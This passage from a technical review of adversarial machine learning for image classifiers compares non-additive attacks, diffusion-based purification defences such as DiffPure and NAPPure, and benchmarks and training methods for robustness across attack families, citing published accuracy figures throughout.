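| AutoAttack | 76.8% | 0.921 | 91.6% | 0.929 |
| CW | 84.1% | 0.944 | 85.0% | 0.978 |
| DASH | 99.8% | 0.944 | 97.0% | 0.965 |

DASH beat AdvAD on both success and similarity against every network it attacked directly. When Nafi and colleagues tested images made for one CIFAR-100 network on two others, AdvAD succeeded slightly more often in one of three cases (64.7% compared with 63.3%). DASH's advantage over CW, which dates from 2017, is narrower. Without any clean-up, CW also fooled the CIFAR-100 network on every image, at the same similarity. But CW stops lowering the probability of the right label once the network mislabels the image, while DASH continues, so clean-up can undo CW's changes. After the most effective clean-up method, CW's success on CIFAR-100 fell to 57.7%, while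 DASH's was 99.6%.

DASH's average success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 51.9% with one stage to 99.5% with two. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape poor local optima. It may also allow a larger change. Most of the ten attacks have a limit of 7/255, and if each stage measures it from its own input, three stages can reach a total of 21/255. SSIM fell from 0.985 to 0.946 when they added the second stage, which is consistent with a larger change. The formula penalises low SSIM but sets no firm limit, so these success rates cannot be converted into robust accuracies at a stated budget.

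### Generator or measure?

AdvAD, CW and DASH don't use an image generator, yet their altered images stay closer to the originals than DiffAttack's do in most of these tests. Similarly, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) report in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* that they used an L-infinity attack to win the 2021 CVPR challenge for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet, which drew 1,559 teams. For each image, they raised the budget in small steps until the altered image also fooled a separate validation model. Their average image quality was 23.91% above the runner-up's.

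When the aim is a small change, then, a good search matters more than a generator. The exact measure may matter less than the search too. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in DASH's objective, average success on CIFAR-100 barely moved, from 99.77% to 99.84%. Even the LPIPS distance did not improve, rising slightly from 0.0139 to 0.0155. (These values come from a differently scaled version of LPIPS than the budgets above.)

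Most of these scores also put generators at a disadvantage, because SSIM, LPIPS and the norms all compare the altered image with its original. A generator that redraws a wall in a different but plausible texture scores badly, although someone who never saw the original might notice nothing. On MUSIQ, which is computed without the original, DiffAttack was less than one point behind AdvAD and 3.4 points ahead of PGD. However, Li and colleagues show diffusion-based images with obviously unnatural colours and textures, especially in complex scenes. It is still unclear whether people would generally notice the changes, because the comparisons of AdvAD and DASH with these attacks used automatic scores, which matched people's ratings poorly in the study by Fazlija and colleagues.

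A generator is more useful than a perceptual distance when the change is meant to be visible. A perceptual bound large enough to include thick fog would, like a norm bound, also allow changes that turn a car into something else. A generator trained on foggy photographs can produce the fog without allowing every other change of the same size.

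## Undoing a non-additive change before classification

A defender can also use a generator to turn an altered image back into a clean one before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which train only on clean images. The classifier needs no retraining.

### Purification by adding and removing noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first adds random noise to the received image:

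x_t = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1

A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, five times the usual additive budget of 8/255 (0.063 on this scale). This noise obscures the attacker's pattern but leaves the large shapes in the picture, and the model fills in plausible detail around them. The noise must be strong enough to obscure the pattern without also destroying the object.

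Nie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the L2 distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most ‖x_adv − x‖ plus terms that grow with the amount of noise added during purification. The first term is only 0.5 for additive noise of that length, but it is 32 for the striped image that moved sideways by one pixel, so the bound doesn't guarantee that purification brings that image close to the clean one.

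An upper bound doesn't prove that purification fails, but there are other reasons to expect it to do poorly. A sticker or a displaced edge is a large shape, so it survives the noise along with the object. A blurred photograph has already lost its fine detail, and the model may not restore it because a blurred picture is also plausible.

In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under L-infinity noise and 55.0% under stAdv, the flow-field attack. DiffPure also had to add more noise to get its best results against stAdv. Still, its accuracy there was slightly higher than the 53.9% of a network trained on stAdv. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that purification helps against spatial attacks. However, Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are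 sensitive to colour.

### Searching for the image and the change together

NAPPure, by Nan and colleagues, assumes that the defender knows the kind of change, f, but not its parameters, e. It searches for a clean image x and parameters e that together explain the received image. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a pair is proportional to p(x) · p(e) · p(x_adv | x, e). Taking negative logarithms and approximating each factor gives a loss with three terms:

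‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(e) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − f(x, e)‖²

The first term stands for the likelihood of the image. It is small if D, the diffusion model's denoiser, nearly recovers x after noise is added to it. The second term is the prior on the parameters, which penalises strong changes and is lowest at the identity value. The third is the reconstruction error, which is zero if applying the change to x gives exactly the received image.

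Suppose an attacker blurs the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), which gives (0.475, 0.475, 0.55). Both the blurred image with no blur and the original image with the true blur reproduce this result exactly. For blur, φ is the squared distance between the kernel and the identity kernel (0, 1, 0), so it is 0 for the first explanation and 0.375 for the second. With λ₁ = 0.001, the value that Nan and colleagues use for blur, the original scores better overall if its likelihood term is at least 0.0004 lower than the blurred image's. With λ₁ = 1 it would have to be 0.375 lower, and the search would probably leave the blur in place.

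The search works as follows:

1. It sets x to the received image and e to the identity value.
2. It draws random noise with σ between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes a gradient step on x to lower the first and third terms.
3. It takes a gradient step on e to lower the second and third terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually 500 times in all, and passes the final x to the classifier.

At the start, the reconstruction error is zero and the prior is at its minimum, so only the likelihood term changes the image x. As x becomes sharper than the received image, the reconstruction error grows, and e moves towards a blur that accounts for the difference.

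For a flow field, φ is the squared length of the field, and for a patch it is the patch's size, so φ is zero when nothing changes. A patch's position and size have no gradients, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to imitate pasting a patch and compute the gradients through that network.

### Additive noise as a special case

Nan and colleagues prove that their objective reduces to ordinary purification when the change is additive. Suppose f(x, e) = x + e and every e is equally likely. For any candidate x, choosing e = x_adv − x makes the reconstruction error zero, and this e is as likely as any other. The last two terms of the objective then drop out, and the search maximises only the likelihood of x, as an earlier purifier called LM does. Only the starting point ties the result to the received image, so x can drift into another class.

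The additive version in the experiments differs slightly from LM, because its prior is φ(e) = ‖e‖² instead of a uniform one. For a given x, the best choice of e leaves a total penalty of:

λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · ‖x_adv − x‖²

With the weights used on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the penalty's coefficient is about 0.1. The penalty keeps x close to the received image, which may be why NAPPure did better than LM even against additive noise.

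The same reasoning applies when each pixel can be multiplied by its own arbitrary factor. If all pixel values are positive, setting e = x_adv/x makes any candidate x fit x_adv exactly. Knowing the kind of change should therefore help most when the family of possible changes is too small to fit every candidate image, as with a blur kernel of 25 numbers.

### Results on traffic signs and photographs

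Nan and colleagues tested 512 images each from GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The blur attack used a nearly uniform 5-by-5 kernel, and the patch attack used a 7-by-7 square in the centre. Flow fields were smooth, with shifts of up to 1.2 pixels on GTSRB and 3 on CIFAR-10. Additive noise went up to 24/255 on GTSRB and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

For each test, adversarial training used the kind of change being tested, and NAPPure was told which kind it was. NAPPure-joint, which was not told, chains all four kinds together and learns a weight for each that sets how much to mix the changed image with the unchanged one. Where clean accuracy differs between tests, the figure is the average.

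| GTSRB | Clean | Blur | Patch | Flow field | Additive | Average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.1% | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.5% | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% | 37.3% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% | 47.6% |
| LM | 93.2% | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% | 38.7% |
| NAPPure | 93.8% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
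| NAPPure-joint | 93.8% | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% | 59.3% |

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Blur | Patch | Flow field | Additive | Average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.7% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial training | 79.9% | 20.1% | 76.4% | 14.3% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% | 57.8% |
| LM | 85.0% | 60.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 70.1% | 44.9% |
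| NAPPure | 89.1% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| NAPPure-joint | 87.3% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% | 59.7% |

(The published average for NAPPure on CIFAR-10 is 66.94%, but its four scores average 68.55%.)

Flow fields were the hardest change for NAPPure on both datasets, but it still beat DiffPure on them by 25 to 30 points. On CIFAR-10, NAPPure's flow-field version lowered clean accuracy to 84.4%. NAPPure-joint, which does not need the kind of change specified, beat DiffPure by 12 points on GTSRB but by only two on CIFAR-10.

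The adversarially trained networks are a weak baseline. Under additive noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept 35.4% accuracy, while the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training did work well against patches on CIFAR-10, where it matched NAPPure.

Nan and colleagues also combined all four changes, each at reduced strength, in a single attack on GTSRB. Accuracy under this attack was 54.5% with NAPPure-joint, 30.0% with DiffPure and 15.8% with LM. Chaining the four changes without the learned weights gave 37.1%.

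On 512 ImageNet photographs, NAPPure averaged 37.8% over the four attacks, compared with 29.6% for DiffPure. Its advantage almost disappeared against blur (21.5% compared with 20.8%). Against flow fields, it also scored 21.5%, while LM scored 18.0% and DiffPure 7.8%.

### What the defender must know and tune

Even NAPPure-joint needs a list of possible changes, and its list does not include hue shifts or shadows. The exact size of a change matters less than whether its kind is listed. On GTSRB, the patch version scored 85.2% against 5-by-5 patches and 68.0% against 9-by-9 patches.

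A bigger concern is that Nan and colleagues chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each kind of attack, using attacked validation images. For flow fields on GTSRB, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights. If λ₁ is too high, e stays near zero, and the reconstruction term then keeps x close to the distorted image.

The same search included λ₂ = 0, which removes the reconstruction term and leaves plain likelihood maximisation, as in LM. This scored 45–48%, so modelling the displacement added only about ten points. In the main comparison, LM scored 8.8%, 43 points below NAPPure. The validation attack targeted the bare classifier, and LM may have used other settings, such as fewer steps. Either could explain why the two gaps differ, but much of NAPPure's lead over LM may not come from modelling the change.

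The number of steps needs tuning too. Against patches on GTSRB, accuracy was 63.5% after 100 steps, 72.3% after 200, 74.2% after 500 and 60.7% after 1,000. The explanation with the lowest loss is apparently not the clean image, and the method works partly because it stops early.

### Attacking through the purifier

A white-box attacker should compute gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. Nan and colleagues call their attack white-box for each defence, but they ran APGD on the general attack objective, L(c(f(x, e)), y), which contains the classifier c but no purifier. They do not state whether the gradients passed through the 500 steps or whether the attacker averaged over the random noise.

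These details have greatly changed DiffPure's scores. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the original tests used inaccurate gradients. They computed more accurate ones by backpropagating through a shortened denoising process. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, fixed several errors in earlier code for exact gradients. They also objected to judging a randomised defence by one purified copy, since an attacker can often submit the same image again. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity noise of 8/255. The classifiers and diffusion models vary somewhat.

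| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | 79.1% |
| Nie and colleagues, original test | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened process | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten copies | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten copies must be right | 17.2% |

The 79.1% is therefore probably far too high, and NAPPure's scores are doubtful too because they come from the same kind of test. They are still evidence that NAPPure can restore blurred, covered and distorted images, but they are little evidence of how well it handles images that an attacker has optimised against it.

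NAPPure is also harder to attack properly than DiffPure. Each of its updates is a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. Kassis and colleagues found this problem in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its reported accuracy was 92.7%, but when the attack included the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.8% for a majority vote of 128 copies and to 2.7% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

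Computing time is another obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that processed only 16 images a day on one A100 graphics processor, through a purifier with just nine diffusion steps. At that rate, 512 images would take 32 days. Attacking through NAPPure would probably take longer, since it has 500 steps.

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) studied purifiers that optimise the image at test time, as NAPPure does. Their own purifier kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker approximated the gradient with a single step, and 71.1% under a different attack that went through the whole optimisation. A variant with a learned model of the attacker's noise kept 87.5% in the second test, which covered only 128 images.

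*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers more carefully, though only against additive noise. Its attack passes exact gradients through every denoising step and averages over the noise. The paper then repeats the attack with more steps and larger budgets. The extra steps alone lower one purifier's accuracy by 15 points.

### Non-additive attacks on purifiers

Kassis and colleagues also built a non-additive attack against purifiers. It gives every pixel its own small blur kernel, learns the kernels together with some additive noise, and limits the LPIPS distance to 0.05. Neighbouring pixels change together, so the noise that DiffPure adds hides the change less well. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 0.8%.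 NAPPure's blur version assumes one kernel for the whole image, so it does not model this attack's per-pixel kernels.

The variant with the learned noise model kept 90.1% accuracy when Wesego and Rooshenas tested it against the same attack on samples of 64 images. The noise model treats the change as additive, so if the score is reliable, a purifier may not need the right formula for a non-additive change. But the score is only a few points below clean accuracy, so the attack may instead have failed to find useful gradients.

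*ShapePuri* (Li and Kainz, 2026) reports 84.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 81.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Despite its name, the method has no purification step at inference. It is a form of adversarial training that adds copies of each image with randomly altered textures, and others in which a smooth field brightens the object and darkens the background. This training might help against changes in lighting, but the paper reports results only for additive attacks.

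Even the additive score of 81.6% is uncertain, because Li and Kainz say that the attacked and trained models have the same architecture but do not make clear whether they have the same weights. If the attack used the weights from before the training, it was a transfer attack, and a white-box attack could lower the score considerably.

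## Whether training against one kind of change protects against others

A defender seldom knows which kind of change an attacker will use, so it matters whether training on one kind also helps against the rest. This is hard to measure because the budgets for different kinds of change have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a ratio bound of 1.04 is stronger or weaker than a shift of three pixels. If a network trained on noise keeps 50% accuracy under noise and 10% under shifts, the training may not protect against shifts, or the shifts may have been stronger than the noise. The comparison of additive and multiplicative training on video had this problem even though both budgets could be converted into pixel values.

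### Matching the budgets

One solution is to match attacks by the damage they do to a reference model. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this for ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that the defender has not trained on. For each attack, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained networks against the attack at many sizes. For each test size, they recorded the best accuracy that any of these networks reached, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA).
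2. They took as the smallest size the largest one that barely lowers the ATA (to within 3 points of 87%, the accuracy on clean images). The largest size is the one at which the ATA falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.
3. They doubled the size repeatedly between these limits and kept the six sizes whose ATAs came closest to those of six sizes of L-infinity noise.

The score for a new network is its total accuracy at the six sizes, divided by the total ATA and multiplied by 100. If the six ATAs add up to 360 and the network's accuracies to 180, the score is 50. A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. Using six sizes helps keep one favorable size from making a network look more robust than it is. For example, one network trained on L2 noise seemed robust to warped images when the warps were small, but not when they were large.

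Matching by damage also has a weakness, because the ATA depends on the strength of the attack's optimiser. Better Wasserstein attacks did as much damage as the original at a twentieth of the radius, so a benchmark calibrated with the original would have set the budget far too high.

A perceptual distance puts the budgets of different attacks in a common unit, and using it doesn't require training any networks. It is only a rough guide, because in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed one attack's changes three times as often as another's at the same perceptual budget.

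Human judgement can also set an upper limit on the budgets. A 2023 revision of the benchmark paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has eight main attacks at three strengths. Four people labelled each image from a multiple-choice list, and their majority label was correct for 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of images attacked at medium strength. The hardest attack for people was Glitch, which turns the picture grey and shifts the colour channels in horizontal bars. They labelled 80.2% of those images correctly, and another 16% were too corrupted or ambiguous. These results do not show that the eight attacks are equally visible.

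### Training on noise, testing on everything else

The 2019 benchmark tested networks on L1 noise, elastic warps, noise in JPEG frequencies, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, L-infinity noise | Average score, six other attacks |
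|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on noise clearly helps against the other attacks. But raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 made the network more robust to L-infinity noise and less robust to all the other attacks, so someone who tested only L-infinity noise would have chosen the worse network.

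The 2023 version uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks at medium strength. The attacks include snow, warps, a wood-grain pattern and coloured polygons.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity noise, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
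| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

L2 training again did better than L-infinity training. DINOv2, a large modern network that was not trained against attacks, did better than either ResNet with the top score of 27.7%, so robustness to other changes does not have to come from robustness to noise. That score may be too high, because the eight attacks use plain PGD and a better optimiser might lower it considerably. When Kaufmann and colleagues used AutoAttack's stronger methods, DINOv2's accuracy under noise fell from 15.3% to zero, while that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

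The benefit of adversarial training also depends on an attacker choosing changes that cause errors. When the eight attacks used random settings instead of optimised ones, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one 43.2%. Most of that 12-point gap comes from the L2-trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

### Cross-tests between families

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained networks on one family of attacks at a time and tested each network on 12 attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for four of these families, with budgets of 0.5 for L2, 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.05 for stAdv (the flow-field attack) and 0.06 for recolouring with ReColorAdv. Union accuracy covers all 12 attacks, including the eight from the 2023 benchmark.

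| Training | Clean | L2 | L-infinity | stAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 0.1% |
| L-infinity | 85.5% | 59.4% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 1.3% |
| stAdv | 87.1% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.6% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 0.0% |

Protection carries over between noise and recolouring, which both change pixel values in place, but hardly at all between either of these and moving pixels. No network has a union accuracy above 1.3%, so an attacker who can choose among the 12 attacks almost always succeeds.

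Protection can also work in only one direction. The benchmark's Elastic attack is a version of stAdv that smooths the flow field. The network trained on stAdv kept 76.0% accuracy under Elastic, close to the 79.5% of a network trained on Elastic, but the Elastic-trained network kept only 7.5% under stAdv. This makes sense because stAdv can also produce warps that aren't smooth.

If the defender can train on only one family, norm-bounded noise seems to be the best choice. Average accuracy over the 12 attacks was 48.7% after L-infinity training and 44.3% after L2 training, but only 16.6% after training on Gabor noise and 20.8% after training on snow. L-infinity training did better than L2 training here, the opposite of the benchmark's result, but the L2 budget was small. With an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues found L2 training slightly better on their eight attacks, at 45.8%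 versus 41.5% for L-infinity training.

The effect of the budget is even clearer on ImageNette, a set of ordinary-sized photographs in ten ImageNet classes. The L2-trained network had an accuracy of 90.2% on clean images and 84.0% under L2 noise of length 1, but 10.7% under stAdv and 7.7% under L-infinity noise. The L-infinity-trained network had an accuracy of 82.5% on clean images, 56.9% under L-infinity noise, 61.3% under stAdv and 71.6% under recolouring. Its union accuracy over the four attacks was 50.3%, compared with 3.2% for the L2-trained network.

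The L2-trained network may have done worse against moved pixels because the changes it trained on were too small. L2 noise of length 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour photograph, changes each value by only 0.66/255, a twelfth of the L-infinity limit. The result therefore doesn't show that only L-infinity training can help against moved pixels.

### Training on several attacks at once

One remedy is to train on all the attacks one can think of. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this in 2019. For each image, the trainer runs every attack and minimises either the highest loss or the average loss. If noise gives a loss of 0.2 and a warp gives 1.4, minimising the highest loss trains only on the warp, while minimising the average gives both equal weight. In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter combined several norms in a single attack. At each step, the attack tries one change for each norm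 and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

Dai and colleagues compared the two objectives on CIFAR-10 with a method that takes less compute, picking one attack at random for each batch. Union accuracy now covers only the four attacks in the table. The single-attack rows come from separate training runs, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Training | Clean | L2 | L-infinity | stAdv | Recolouring | Union |
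|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 28.4% | 2.1% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| L-infinity only | 85.9% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 14.9% | 62.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of four | 87.8% | 68.6% | 42.0% | 39.6% | 67.9% | 30.4% |
| Worst of four | 84.3% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 52.3% | 65.1% | 37.4% |
| Random choice of four | 86.3% | 65.9% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 68.4% | 30.8% |

Worst-case training gave the highest union accuracy, but the resulting network was seven points less accurate on clean inputs than the L2-trained network and 12 points less accurate under L2 noise. Under L-infinity noise, it was ten points less accurate than the L-infinity-trained network. Worst-case training took 61 hours, compared with 13 for random choice.

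Adding a similar attack to training helps much less. In the 2019 benchmark, Kang and colleagues trained on the worse of L-infinity and L2 noise for each image. The average score on the six other attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9 at best. Training took twice the computation, and clean accuracy was 68.4% instead of 76.8%.

A network can also learn which noise to train on. Meta Noise Generation, which aims for robustness to several norms at once, reached 51.1% on a CIFAR-10 version of the eight-attack benchmark, with 88.9% clean accuracy. That is about 11 points better than an L-infinity-trained network in the same comparison, which scored 39.8% with 86.5% clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger gain because they compare the result with an L2-trained network that scored 21.4%.

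Better training data can produce similar gains without any new attack. PixMix blends training images with pictures such as fractals. Adding it to L-infinity training at 8/255 raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Networks trained on 50 million generated images and a single kind of noise reached an average of about 51%, with clean accuracy of 92% to 95%. Their training budgets were smaller, which explains some of the clean accuracy.

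### Penalising changes in the output

Another approach is to train on one attack and also penalise how far it can move the network's output. Let h(x) be the list of class scores for image x. Variation regularisation, from 2022, adds this penalty to the training loss:

λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂, over all pairs of allowed altered images x′ and x″

Dai and colleagues use a simpler version, adversarial L2 regularisation, which compares one altered image with the original:

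λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂, over all allowed altered images x′

The first maximum is at least as large as the second and at most twice as large, because one can go from x′ to x″ through x.

They justify the penalty with a theorem about any two attacks. Suppose that moving the output by a distance t changes the loss by at most M · t. The difference between the average losses under the two attacks is then at most

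M · average of (largest output change under attack 1 + largest output change under attack 2)

plus a term for sampling error. The proof goes from one altered output to the clean output and from there to the other altered output. If neither attack can move the output far, a network that does well under one must do well under the other.

This bound is loose for the three-pixel classifier. If the loss is the negative of the score, M is 1. Additive noise of 4/255 moves the score by at most 0.078, and changes within a ratio bound of 1.04 move it by at most 0.103. The theorem's bound is therefore 0.181, but the losses under the two attacks differ by only 0.025. The theorem also requires the output to change little under both attacks. A network that gives every image the same output meets this requirement, but training on the first attack does not guarantee it for the second.

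In practice, adding variation regularisation to L2 training on CIFAR-10 raised average accuracy over the 12 attacks from 44.3% to 48.9% and union accuracy from 0.1% to 5.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 90.0%. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, adding it to perceptual training raised average accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

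A stronger version of the simpler penalty, with λ = 1, had a much larger effect. It raised the L2-trained network's accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% under stAdv and from 44.9% to 65.5% under recolouring. Union accuracy over the four attacks rose from 1.2% to 31.3%, almost as high as after training on all four, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

This gain may be overstated. Dai and colleagues tested L2 and L-infinity noise with AutoAttack, but ran stAdv and recolouring attacks for only 20 steps. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points under L-infinity noise and by 46 points under stAdv. A penalty that flattens the output also shrinks the gradients an attacker follows, so a longer stAdv attack could reveal more errors. Laidlaw and Feizi used 300 steps for recolouring and found that 100 were too few.

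### Adding attacks one after another

A defender who learns of a new attack may not want to train from scratch. Continual robust training updates the existing network instead. The main experiment used this sequence:

1. Train on L2 noise for 100 passes through the data.
2. When stAdv becomes known, continue for 10 passes at a low learning rate.
3. Do the same for L-infinity noise, and then for recolouring.

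If each update trains only on the new attack, the network loses robustness to earlier ones. Training on stAdv lowered accuracy under L2 noise from 69.7% to 45.5%, and then training on L-infinity noise lowered accuracy under stAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty, accuracy fell less, from 69.8% to 62.2% under L2 noise and from 61.5% to 47.3% under stAdv.

Continuing to train on the old attacks as well works better. A method by Croce and Hein picks one known attack for each batch, favoring those that cause more errors. After all three updates, this gave 29.4% union accuracy and 86.6% clean accuracy. Adding the penalty raised these to 34.9% and 87.6%, with 27 hours of training in total. Worst-case training from scratch was 2.5 points better on union accuracy and 3.3 points worse on clean images.

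The network trained on L2 noise with the penalty already had a union accuracy of 31.3% before the updates, which raised it only to 34.9%. The results are also specific to CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the updates with the penalty reached 42.6%, compared with 55.3% for worst-case training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy after the updates was 8.1% with the penalty and 10.6% without it, compared with 18.7% for worst-case training from scratch.

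### Giving the network the budget

Training can be too specialised to one size of change, even when the kind of change stays the same. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity noise of different sizes. Training at 1/255 gave 93.1% accuracy on clean images and 20.5% under a PGD attack at 8/255. Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 84.1% but raised accuracy under the same attack to 43.1%.

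Their own network takes the budget ε as a second input. A small added network converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the features:

new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · features + B(ε)

During training, ε varies at random, with extra weight on zero, and the attacker uses the same ε that the network receives. Giving the network ε adds 4.6% to its number of parameters. The network reached 93.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.1% for a network with ordinary training. At 8/255 it reached 45.2%, two points above the network trained at that budget. A standard network trained on random budgets reached 87.6% on clean images and 39.2% at 8/255.

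However, the two figures for the new network come from different settings, ε = 0 for the clean images and ε = 8/255 for the attacked ones. A real defender has to choose a setting without knowing whether an image is clean. Hou and Liu report that the network also copes with mismatched budgets, but the two figures do not measure this. The network can also be much less accurate than one trained for a specific budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger architecture, it kept 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% after training at that budget. All these tests use one family of changes, and extending the idea to several families would mean giving the network the kind of change as well as its size.

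### Why families can conflict

Some of these trade-offs may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, no classifier can resist both changes in certain pairs.

Suppose each input has 101 numbers and belongs to class A or class B. The first number is +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Each of the other 100 is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.3 for class A and −0.3 for class B. One attacker may change every number by up to 0.6 (L-infinity noise). Another may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (L1 noise).

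Each attack alone is easy to resist. A classifier that uses only the first number is always right under L-infinity noise, because the noise can't lower +1 below 0.4. The other 100 numbers add up to about 30 for class A, with a standard deviation of 10. L1 noise can lower this total by at most 2, so a classifier that uses the total is still right 99.7% of the time.

No classifier can resist both attacks. The L-infinity attacker can take an input from class A, subtract 0.6 from each of the 100 weak numbers so that they look like class B, and leave the first number at +1. The L1 attacker can take an input from class B and change its first number from −1 to +1. The resulting inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks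 add up to at most 100%.

The conflict depends on the attack budgets. If the L-infinity attacker may change each number by only 0.1, the classifier that adds up the weak numbers resists both attacks. The total for class A still averages 20 under the L-infinity attack, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

Another argument is that a network that resists a family of changes has to ignore whatever those changes alter, which may include information that determines the class. Each added family removes more information that the network could have used. Rotation by 180° turns a 6 into a 9, so a classifier that ignores all rotations can't tell them apart. The certified digit classifier tested by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made this kind of error, as did the robot controller that picked up the wrong ball after training on random hues.

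Experiments support a trade-off but not an absolute conflict. On CIFAR-10, worst-case training on four attacks gave 10 to 12 points lower accuracy under L-infinity and L2 noise than training specifically for each, but its union accuracy was 37.4%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNette, training on all four attacks was as accurate under L-infinity noise as training on that noise alone (56.9%), more accurate under the other three attacks, and slightly more accurate on clean images (83.3% compared with 82.5%). Too much invariance also doesn't explain most of the errors on the eight-attack benchmark, because people still label about 91% of those images correctly, while the best network in the table scores 27.7%.
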